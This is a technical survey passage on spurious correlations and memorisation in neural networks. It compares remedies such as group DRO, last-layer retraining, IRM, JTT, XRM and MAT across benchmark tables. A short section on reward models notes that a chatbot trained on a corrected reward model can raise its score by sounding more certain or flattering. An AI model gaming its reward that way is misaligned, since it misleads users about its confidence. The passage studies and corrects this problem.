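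Memorising the antique sled helps on new pictures only if the network links the label to the sled's shape, because another antique sled will have a similar shape. If the network links the label to a scratch on the print instead, it fits the training picture equally well but gains nothing on new ones.

### Three kinds of memorisation

Bayat and colleagues also accept that memorisation can be harmless or useful, and they use a small regression problem to separate the cases. The correct output depends on one core feature. They add random errors to the training labels and example-specific noise to each input, with the noise's standard deviation set to one of three values. They train every model until its loss is below 10⁻⁶, so all of them fit the wrong labels as well as the right ones.

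With weak input noise (0.0001), the model learned the correct function and used the noise only to fit the errors in the labels. Its output had a narrow spike at each training example and was accurate everywhere else. Bayat and colleagues call this "good" memorisation, although here it is harmless rather than useful.

When the input noise was ten times as strong, the model could use the noise to fit the labels before it had fully learned the core function. It reached the same training loss but made worse predictions on new inputs. This is the "bad" kind of memorisation, and it is what happens to the exceptions in the loophole argument.

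"Ugly" memorisation occurred when there was no input noise. The model could use only the core feature, so it distorted the function it learned to fit every wrong label, and its predictions were also poor between the training examples.

The last result seems to contradict the theorem, in which removing the noise made the model generalise, but the labels differ between the two settings. In the theorem, the core feature explains every label, so without noise the model has nothing left to memorise once it has learned that feature. In the regression problem, no feature of the input explains the errors in the labels, so it helps if the model can fit those errors using something other than the core feature.

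The same distinction shows when Feldman's argument applies and when that of Bayat and colleagues does. A waterbird on land is an exception to the shortcut, but it has the same core features as more than a thousand waterbirds on water, so one rule covers both. The small reweighted models of Sagawa and colleagues classified over 73% of the worst group correctly, which shows that a model can learn much of this rule. Memorising the 56 exceptions one by one is a poor substitute for it. The network has no such rule for the antique sled, since ordinary sleds may provide too little information about it, and memorising its label is the best available option.

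Feldman's theorem concerns average accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data, whereas Bayat and colleagues study accuracy when the correlation disappears. In the example with the noisy core feature, the network that uses the background and memorises 100 exceptions would get about 90% of new pictures right if the correlation stayed the same, and the network that uses the core feature would get about 84%. Without the correlation, the accuracy of the network that uses the background would fall to 50%, and that of the other would stay at about 84%.

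A real training set contains both kinds of example, and some pictures belong to both, such as the only picture of a rare duck species, taken in a forest. The memorisation score alone isn't enough to tell them apart, because a duck in front of bamboo, an antique sled and a mislabelled sparrow may all have high scores. If the network learns the core feature better, held-out predictions on the duck in front of bamboo should improve, so its score should fall, while the sparrow's score should stay high for as long as the network fits its wrong label.

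## Remedies that use known groups or edited examples

A developer who knows that backgrounds mislead a bird classifier can label the background of each picture and sort the training set into groups by bird type and background. Training can then give the 56 waterbirds on land more influence than their 1% share of the average loss. The developer can also edit the pictures, for instance by replacing the lake behind a duck with a forest.

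### Group DRO

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues developed a version for large neural networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. If *L*(*g*; θ) is the average loss on the training examples in group *g*, the method looks for the parameters θ that minimise

max over groups *g* of *L*(*g*; θ)

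Suppose a network's average loss is 0.05 on landbirds on land, 0.1 on waterbirds on water, 0.6 on landbirds on water and 2.0 on waterbirds on land. With the Waterbirds group sizes, the ERM loss is only 0.10, but the group DRO loss is 2.0.

Training only on the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight *q*(*g*) and changes the weights gradually. Each step has three parts:

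1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for every group, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by its group's new weight.

Suppose all four weights are 0.25, η is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. That group's weight becomes 0.25 × e^0.2 = 0.305, and the four weights add up to 1.055. After they are rescaled to add up to 1, waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.289 and each other group has 0.237. These changes compound over repeated updates. If the algorithm draws each group ten times, and the loss stays at 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the others, the weight for waterbirds on land rises to 0.69 and each other weight falls to 0.10. The weight for waterbirds on land falls again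 once that group's loss drops below the others.

Fixed group weights can't always achieve the same result as group DRO. Suppose training could produce three networks, with losses on two groups of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). The second has the lowest worst-group loss. But any fixed weighting gives the first or third an average loss of at most 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the second, so training never selects the second. Sagawa and colleagues use a similar example to show that group DRO and reweighting can differ for neural networks, although they can be equivalent when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped).

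### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

Once a large network has fitted every training example, its training loss is close to zero in every group, so it is nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried to keep their networks from fitting every example, either by penalising squared weights much more strongly (10,000 times the usual penalty on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA) or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

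| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation alone made ERM worse, because the training errors it caused fell mainly on the rare examples. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. This fits the earlier finding that preventing memorisation helps on real images only when the exceptions also have enough weight in the loss.

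The explanation doesn't fully account for group DRO's result on Waterbirds with standard settings. The network fitted every training picture, yet its worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher than with ERM. The group weights may have led the network to rely on the birds before the loss reached zero.

Small groups also have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

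### Balancing the groups

A simpler remedy is *subsampling*, which removes examples until all groups are the same size. In Waterbirds, this leaves only 224 training pictures. Idrissi and colleagues compared subsampling with reweighting, which they implemented by drawing examples from each group equally often. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 combinations of settings and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which are labelled examples set aside for this purpose.

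Across the four standard datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% for ERM, 78.4% for reweighting, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for group DRO. Subsampling was the fastest, at about 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO.

Most of group DRO's lead came from MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0% and neither balancing method reached 70%. Negation words are a mild shortcut in this dataset, and most sentence pairs don't contain them. Subsampling still discards about 96% of the pairs to remove the shortcut. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this loss of data cancels the benefit, and that reweighting has a similar effect when training stops after a few epochs.

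Reweighting by *class* needs no group labels in the training set. Only 15% of people in CelebA are blond, so drawing blond and non-blond people equally often also gives blond men more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy from 79.7% to 82.9%. Subsampling by class worked less well. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 61.3% for ERM. Subsampling by class can discard many examples from a small group that belongs to a large class.

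### Why reweighting fades

The effect of reweighting can disappear during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested class weights at ratios of up to 256 to 1. The class weights strongly affected networks early on, but after enough epochs most ratios gave results indistinguishable from ordinary training. A penalty on the network's squared weights restored some of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and found consistent results.

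The logistic loss shows how this happens in a linear classifier. For an example with weight *w* and a large margin *m*, the gradient is roughly proportional to

*w*e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − ln *w*))

A weight of *w* has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by ln *w*. To give the 56 waterbirds on land the same total weight as the 3,498 landbirds on land, each needs a weight of about 62, and ln 62 is 4.1. A difference of 4.1 matters a lot when other margins are around 2 but much less when they are around 20. If the classifier can separate the training data, the margins keep growing, and the classifier approaches the same max-margin solution whatever the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) similarly shows theoretically that, for linear models on separable data, weights affect the speed of convergence.

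A penalty on large weights stops the margins from growing, so the 4.1 still has an effect. Subsampling has a more lasting effect because it removes some of the examples that determine the max-margin classifier. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting, 10.3 for group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that subsampling can help a max-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. A larger group contains more of these examples, which can push the decision boundary towards smaller groups. Subsampling the groups to equal size removes this imbalance.

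### Last-layer retraining

These methods retrain the whole network, but the problem may lie mostly in its last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks, each on a different version of Waterbirds, and tested them on images of birds with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Training pictures | Worst group, normal test pictures | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
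|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches bird | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row had never seen an exception, yet it recognised birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on grey. It had the information it needed about birds, but the background outweighed that information. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a picture was roughly the sum of separate scores for the bird and the background. If a duck adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network answers "landbird". Reducing the forest's effect to −0.5 would correct the answer without changing how the network detects ducks.

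Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, does this by retraining only the last layer:

1. Train the network with ERM on the full training set.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Run a held-out set of pictures, with equal numbers from each group, through the fixed part.
4. Train a new last layer on the resulting features by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

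The method repeats the last step on ten random balanced subsets and averages the weights. Retraining on held-out pictures gave better results than retraining on the original training set, probably because the network had already memorised the exceptions in that set.

These networks started from ImageNet training, so they may have learned to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from random weights on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder image. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new last layer could still classify the lower images well when they showed other digits or clothes. It did much less well on cars and trucks unless the top digit didn't match the label in some training images. Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore complex features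 therefore applies more to the networks' answers than to their hidden layers, at least when the core feature isn't too complex.

Last-layer retraining can improve accuracy even when the held-out set seems to have the same imbalance as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the gains came from better group balance, which some methods had introduced indirectly through class balancing or by giving more weight to poorly predicted examples. When the held-out set really had the same group balance as the training set, retraining did not improve on ERM. They had first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge on their average, but this did not happen within the usual training time.

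### Accuracy and cost on the four datasets

The table gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy where the source reports it. The rows from Kirichenko and colleagues include a group DRO result from earlier work. On CivilComments, their worst-group figures cover the 16 overlapping groups.

| Method and source | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
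| ERM, Kirichenko and colleagues | None | 74.9 / 98.1 | 46.9 / 95.3 | 55.6 / 92.1 | 65.9 / 82.8 |
| Last-layer retraining, Kirichenko and colleagues | Validation | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| Group DRO, Kirichenko and colleagues | Training and validation | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| ERM, Idrissi and colleagues | Validation | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 |
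| Reweighted groups, Idrissi and colleagues | Training and validation | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Subsampled groups, Idrissi and colleagues | Training and validation | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO, Idrissi and colleagues | Training and validation | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.9 | 78.0 |

The apparent benefit depends heavily on the baseline. On CelebA, group DRO improves on ERM by 42 points in the first set of results but only 7 in the second. The main difference is that Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy, so their ERM also used the validation set's group labels. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 17.2 for reweighting, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. For most of these methods, the drop from not using validation group labels was larger than the method's gain over tuned ERM.

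Last-layer retraining seems the best choice when group labels are expensive. It needs them only for the validation set, where most of the other methods also use them, and it does about as well as group DRO except on MultiNLI. It reduces average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points compared with ERM, and group DRO reduces it by 1.4 to 4.6. Reweighting lowered it by a similar amount, 1.6 to 2.0 points, on the three datasets Sagawa and colleagues tested.

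### Invariant risk minimisation

A developer may know where the data came from, such as which hospital took each X-ray, without knowing which feature is spurious. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) uses these sources, which it calls environments, in place of groups. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with an example in which 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies between the countries, so a model should ignore it and rely on the cow's shape, which is the same in both.

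IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns those features into an answer. It minimises the total loss over the environments, on condition that the same *w* is the best possible classifier for Φ in every one of them. Since this condition is hard to enforce directly, the practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty:

Σ over environments *e* of [*R*ₑ(Φ) + λ × (d*R*ₑ(*w*Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)²]

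*R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, and Φ now produces the final score. The penalty measures whether scaling all the scores slightly up or down would reduce the loss in that environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on the coloured digits that Pezeshki and colleagues later used, in which shape matches the label 75% of the time. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that uses colour alone does best over the two environments if it gives its answer a probability of 85%. That is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so the penalty terms, before multiplying by λ, add up to 0.015. A classifier that uses shape alone and gives its answer a probability of 75% is calibrated in both, so its penalty is zero. Without the penalty, the total loss is 0.85 for colour and 1.12 for shape, so shape gives the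 lower IRMv1 objective once λ is above about 19.

In the test environment, colour matched the label only 10% of the time. ERM's accuracy fell from 87.4% in training to 17.1%, while IRM's fell from 70.8% to 66.9%. A network given only grey images reached 73.0%, so IRM had removed most of the reliance on colour. IRM's training accuracy was nearly 17 points lower than ERM's, but no classifier based on shape could have exceeded 75%.

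### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that IRM can fail when there are many spurious features. In their linear model, the solution uses only the core features if there are more environments than independent directions in which the spurious features vary. Otherwise, a solution that uses spurious features can meet IRM's condition and have a lower loss.

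Suppose the spurious features are the colour and the brightness of the background. For cows, they average 1 and 3 in the first country, and 3 and 1 in the second. For camels, the averages have the opposite sign, and the noise is the same everywhere. Neither feature has a stable link with the label, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries, so IRM would treat the sum as invariant. Data from a third country where both features average −1 for cows would show that it isn't, because the sum would average −2 for cows there.

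This is consistent with IRM's success on the coloured digits, which had two environments and only one spurious feature. Photographs have many more spurious features, and developers rarely have data from a similarly large number of sources.

More environments may not be enough for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the spurious features on almost all the training data but uses them on inputs from sufficiently different environments. Its IRMv1 penalty is close to zero, so training could select it. If the spurious correlations reverse in a new environment, its accuracy can be almost zero, as with ERM. The result doesn't show that gradient descent will find this predictor.

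IRMv1 also imposes a weaker condition than the original, which allows any classifier on top of Φ. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that testing every linear classifier is equivalent to testing a single scale factor. IRM's success on coloured digits does not carry over to every similar dataset. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried IRM on another version of the coloured digits, with two colours per label. With either two or four environments, IRM did no better than ERM.

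### Edited text and images

Editing examples can break a spurious correlation without requiring environments or many natural exceptions. A *counterfactual pair* is an example and a copy with one feature changed. An editor can change the core feature and the label but keep the spurious feature, or change only the spurious feature and keep the label.

Suppose 100 sentence pairs in a dataset have "never" in the second sentence, and 90 of them are contradictions. For each pair, an editor adds a copy with a small change that reverses whether it is a contradiction but keeps the word "never". The dataset now has 200 pairs with "never", and half are contradictions, so the word no longer predicts the label.

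However, editing can create new cues. If the editor usually removes a contradiction by inserting "sometimes", that word will now predict "not a contradiction". Similarly, cutting out a duck to replace the lake behind it with a forest adds an unnatural edge around the duck. Such edges are less of a problem if the editor also pastes birds onto their usual backgrounds, because the edges then occur with every combination of bird and background. Editing may also leave part of the original spurious feature, such as the lake's blue reflections on the duck.

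Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on images with changed backgrounds, using nine broad classes of object. When they retrained it on the original photographs instead, the network classified 92% of objects correctly on black backgrounds but 86% on random ones. Retraining on random backgrounds improved both results. It also improved accuracy when the backgrounds were paintings, which were not in the retraining data, so the network had not just learned to ignore the scenes it was retrained on. The test objects were still cut out, however, so the network may still have relied partly on their edges. Adding original photographs to the retraining data kept the loss of accuracy on normal photographs small.

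Edits can also change texture, as in stylised images, which keep an object's shape but give it the texture of a painting. Kirichenko and colleagues compared training a whole ResNet-50 on such images with retraining only its last layer. "Shape choices" means the share of the model's answers that match the object's shape when shape and texture point to different classes.

| Part trained | Training images | Shape choices | Accuracy on normal ImageNet |
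|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Normal | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Whole network | Stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Whole network | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Last layer only | Stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Last layer only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% |

Training the whole network on stylised images reduced its reliance on texture far more than retraining only the last layer did, but it also lowered accuracy on normal images by almost 16 points. Mixing in normal images prevented most of that drop but also removed most of the benefit. The fixed features therefore seem to limit how much retraining the last layer can reduce reliance on texture.

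### Corrected reward models

Developers have used the same idea on reward models, which often favour long, flattering or heavily formatted answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on answers edited to teach them not to favour the five features described earlier, which include jargon and flattery. They added ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

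Fine-tuning made the models less likely to choose the answer with more of the unwanted feature for all five features, with the largest corrections for jargon and vagueness. But their rate of disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did, and structured answers equally often, so the edited examples pushed both preferences too low. People sometimes have good reason to prefer a list, so a reward model that always penalises lists is also wrong.

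*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) introduces Crome, a method that deals with the side effects of editing. Crome uses a language model to improve or worsen an answer by changing qualities that should matter, such as accuracy. The rewritten answer may also become longer or gain bullet points, so the reward model could learn to reward those changes instead. Crome therefore also takes two answers to one question, pairs them with an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model has to learn that bullet points alone don't make an answer better.

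Other methods change the reward model itself. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length and then discards the length score. According to the paper, most such methods deal with a single known bias. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a method that separates causal from non-causal features more generally, and reports that it is much less sensitive to length and flattery than strong baselines. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that, in tests, its method was less vulnerable than a standard reward model to answers that are flattering but wrong.

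### When one cue replaces another

Removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. Suppose a reward model scores answers by their length and how confident they sound, with weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. If the developer fixes the weight on length at zero and refits the model, the best weight on confidence rises to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The score no longer uses length directly, but it still favours long answers on average because they tend to sound more confident.

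*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this problem is common because reward models usually rely on several correlated features. It identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely replacements for length. A chatbot trained with the corrected reward model can then raise its score by sounding more certain instead of writing longer answers.

Corrections for length can also remove useful information. According to results collected in *Reward Bias Substitution*, both balancing the training data by length and learning a separate length score made rewards less dependent on length, but lowered overall accuracy at predicting people's preferences. Both methods also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people had good reason to want a longer answer.

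Correcting several features together may make a model less likely to replace one spurious feature with another. When Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues fine-tuned models on several kinds of edited answer at once, the models improved on length, jargon and vagueness without losing quality. The developer still has to know which features to edit, and the model can come to rely on a correlated feature that was left out.

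## Remedies that find the exceptions without group labels

Group DRO, group balancing and edited examples all require someone to identify the spurious feature, and often to label it in thousands of examples. Other methods try to find the exceptions from the way a network behaves on its training data. Most of them follow the same recipe:

1. Train a model that relies on the shortcut.
2. Treat its mistakes on the training examples as likely exceptions.
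3. Train a second model that gives those examples more weight.

The first model's mistakes show which examples are the exceptions, even if nobody has noticed the shortcut. But a large network eventually memorises every exception in the training set, and then it makes no mistakes there that could be used to find them.

### Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure

*Just Train Twice* (JTT), from 2021, is the simplest version. It trains a network with ERM, then trains a new network with more weight on the training examples that the first one misclassified.

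Suppose the first network gets 98% of the majority examples in Waterbirds right and 40% of the exceptions. It misclassifies 91 of the 4,555 majority examples and 144 of the 240 exceptions. If each misclassified example counts 50 times in the second round, the exceptions' share of the total weight rises from 5% to 45%. But if the first network trains for longer, and gets all the majority examples and 95% of the exceptions right, it misclassifies only 12 exceptions, and their share rises to just 15%. The result therefore depends on stopping the first network's training at the right time.

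*Learning from Failure* (LfF), from 2020, instead makes the first network more biased. It trains that network with generalised cross-entropy, (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is the network's probability for the correct label and *q* is a constant. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by *p*^*q*. With *q* = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.93 for an example with *p* = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with *p* = 0.1. Training therefore gives more weight to examples that already have a high *p*, which are mostly those that fit the shortcut.

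A second network trains alongside it and weights each example by

biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + second network's loss)

Suppose the second network's loss on a picture is 0.5. The picture's weight is 0.82 if the biased network's loss on it is 2.3, and 0.17 if that loss is 0.1.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* describes another way to strengthen the bias. After each epoch, the method weights every example by e^(−loss / median loss). An example with zero loss gets a weight of 1, one with the median loss gets 0.37, and one with five times the median loss gets 0.007.

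### Adding a biased model's log-probabilities

Researchers working on language tasks often know what kind of shortcut to expect, so they can build a biased model on purpose. In natural language inference, this model can be a classifier like the one described earlier, which sees only the second sentence of each pair.

The main model then trains together with this fixed classifier as an *ensemble*. If *f*(*x*) is the main model's list of outputs, one for each label, and *b*(*x*) is the biased model's list of probabilities, the training loss is

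cross-entropy of softmax(*f*(*x*) + ln *b*(*x*)) against the label *y*

Softmax turns the summed outputs into probabilities. Suppose the input contains "never" and the biased model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. If the main model's outputs are all zero, the combined probabilities are also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The gradient on the correct label's output then has size 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if that label is "contradiction" and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it is "follows", so the main model learns much more from the exception. After training, the developer discards the biased model and uses *f*(*x*) alone.

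*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* uses the same loss on images, with a network trained mainly on easy examples as the biased model. This can fail if the biased model has also learned core features. For example, a clear image of a duck on a lake may be easy because of the duck as well as the lake. The biased model then already predicts the label well, so the loss gives the main model little training signal for either feature.

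### Cross-risk minimisation

*Cross-risk minimisation* (XRM), from 2023, splits the training set into two random halves, trains a network on each, and uses their held-out predictions. Each picture is new to one of the networks, so memorisation can't hide that network's mistake on it. During training, XRM also changes some labels to match the other network's mistakes, which makes both networks more biased.

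XRM then divides each class into pictures with correct held-out predictions and pictures with wrong ones. A method such as group DRO can use these inferred groups in place of human group labels. XRM can label the validation set in the same way.

### Memorisation-aware training

*Memorisation-aware training* (MAT), the method of Bayat and colleagues, uses the held-out probabilities directly, without forming groups. Their theorem about memorised exceptions motivates this, because it implies that held-out predictions follow the spurious feature. MAT takes those predictions from a trained XRM model and adds their logarithms to the new network's outputs:

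cross-entropy of softmax(*f*(*x*) + ln *p*(*x*)) against the label *y*

This is the ensemble loss with held-out probabilities *p*(*x*) in place of a biased model's ordinary predictions. Suppose a picture of a waterbird has held-out probabilities of 0.1 for "waterbird" and 0.9 for "landbird". The shift favours "landbird" by

ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The new network's output for "waterbird" must therefore exceed its output for "landbird" by 2.2 for the combined probability of "waterbird" to reach 50%, and by 4.4 for it to reach 90%. For a waterbird with the opposite held-out probabilities, the combined probability is already 90% when the new network's two outputs are equal.

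Before using the held-out probabilities, MAT sharpens them, which pushes most of them close to 0 or 1. Without a correction, a wrong prediction could then lead to an enormous margin. To calibrate the probabilities, MAT counts how often examples with each held-out prediction belong to each class. If the XRM networks always predicted the class that matches the background on Waterbirds, they would predict "landbird" for 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds. The calibrated probability of "waterbird" for those pictures would be 1.6%, and a waterbird on land would need an extra margin of ln(3,498/56), or 4.1. A landbird on water would need an extra margin of 1.7.

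The figure of 4.1 equals the effect calculated earlier for reweighting with a weight of 62, so MAT's effect may also fade as training continues. Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting outputs has a lasting effect, and demonstrate this with logistic regression on 100 points. But the shift in that demonstration grows in proportion to the length of the weight vector, so it keeps pace with the margins. MAT's shift is a fixed number, so in a linear classifier that can separate the data, its effect fades just as the weight's does. MAT also stops training early, which may preserve its effect in practice.

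### MAT's results on the four datasets

The table gives the worst-group accuracy that Bayat and colleagues report, including results for three other methods. Logit correction (LC) and unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA) also shift a network's outputs using a biased model, and automatic feature reweighting (AFR) retrains the last layer with more weight on poorly predicted examples.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
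|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| ERM | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| LfF | Validation | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 50.3% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| LC | Validation | 90.5% | 88.1% | – | 70.3% |
| AFR | Validation | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| MAT | Validation | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
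| ERM | None | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| uLA | None | 86.1% | 86.5% | – | – |
| XRM, then group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| MAT | None | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

When validation group labels are available, MAT does better on three datasets than the other methods that use no training group labels, but LC and AFR beat it by more than 2 points on Waterbirds. Without any group labels, MAT and XRM perform almost equally except on CivilComments, where XRM leads by 4.1 points. CivilComments is also the only dataset on which MAT does much worse without validation group labels than with them.

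Small differences in this table mean little because Bayat and colleagues ran ERM, group DRO and MAT themselves but took the other results from the original papers, which used different settings. Their group DRO also scored lower than in the results given earlier, where it reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and about 78% on MultiNLI, so this may explain MAT's lead over group DRO on those two datasets.

### Blurring the training pictures

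JTT needs mistakes from early in training, and XRM needs two extra networks. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) instead looks for exceptions in a single network that has finished training. The idea is that a prediction based on a rule shared by thousands of pictures should survive a small change to any one of them, while a memorised label depends on details of one picture, so the prediction should change easily when that picture is altered.

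The test blurs each training picture and flags it if the network's answer changes. On Waterbirds, this flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Still, 293 of the 462 flagged pictures came from the two majority groups, because those groups are so large.

Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged pictures and retrained the network, drawing equally from the four resulting groups.

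| Training | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land (worst group) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8% | 57.3% | 85.8% |
| Balanced by flags | 81.0% | 80.8% | 88.9% |
| Balanced by true groups | 89.7% | 85.8% | 92.3% |

The detection rates help explain why the gains are uneven. About half of the flagged waterbirds are true exceptions, so balancing raises waterbirds on land from 1.2% to about 13% of the training data. Only a third of the flagged landbirds are exceptions, so landbirds on water rise from 3.8% to about 9%. Balancing with the true groups would bring both to 25%.

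The results don't show that the flagged pictures are memorised. The blur covers about a tenth of the picture's width, so it removes much of the detail in the bird but leaves the colours of the water or forest. A network that used both the bird and the background, and memorised nothing, would also change its answer mostly on exceptions. Blurring new pictures that the network classifies correctly would test this, because it can't have memorised those. The experiment covers only one dataset and one random seed, and doesn't compare the method with JTT or XRM.

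### Clusters in the feature space

The positions of examples in a network's last hidden layer can also reveal exceptions. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares each example's position with the average position, or centre, of every class, and treats the example as an exception if it lies closer to another class's centre than to its own.

Suppose the layer has one coordinate for the background, with values 2 for water and −2 for land, and one for the bird, with values 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. With a 95% correlation in each class, the waterbird centre is at (1.8, 1) and the landbird centre at (−1.8, −1). A waterbird on land is at (−2, 1). Its squared distance is 14.4 from the waterbird centre and 4.0 from the landbird centre, so the method finds it. If the background values were only 1 and −1, the distances would be 3.6 and 4.0, and the method would miss it.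 In this simple model, the method works when

(2ρ − 1)*B*² > 1

where ρ is the share of majority examples and *B* is the size of the spurious feature relative to the core feature.

For each class, the method then averages the centre of the majority examples and the centre of the exceptions. For waterbirds, the midpoint of (2, 1) and (−2, 1) is (0, 1), so the background cancels out. Li and colleagues learn a rescaling of each coordinate that moves examples towards these balanced centres, then train a new classifier equally on both kinds of example.

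Worst-group accuracy reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA and 73.1% on MultiNLI. In a control on Waterbirds, choosing the two subgroups at random gave only 74.0%, so finding the right subgroups matters. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, accuracy rose from 31.2% with ERM to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for group DRO. The CivilComments result of 79.5% is surprisingly high, because group DRO reached only 69.9% in the same comparison with full group labels. The size of this gap means the result should be checked independently before anyone relies on it.

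### Corrections in a few directions

Retraining a whole last layer on a small number of mistakes can change its weights in ways unrelated to the exceptions. MARLA, the method from *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), limits the change to a few directions. Like the other remedies, it starts from a biased network's errors.

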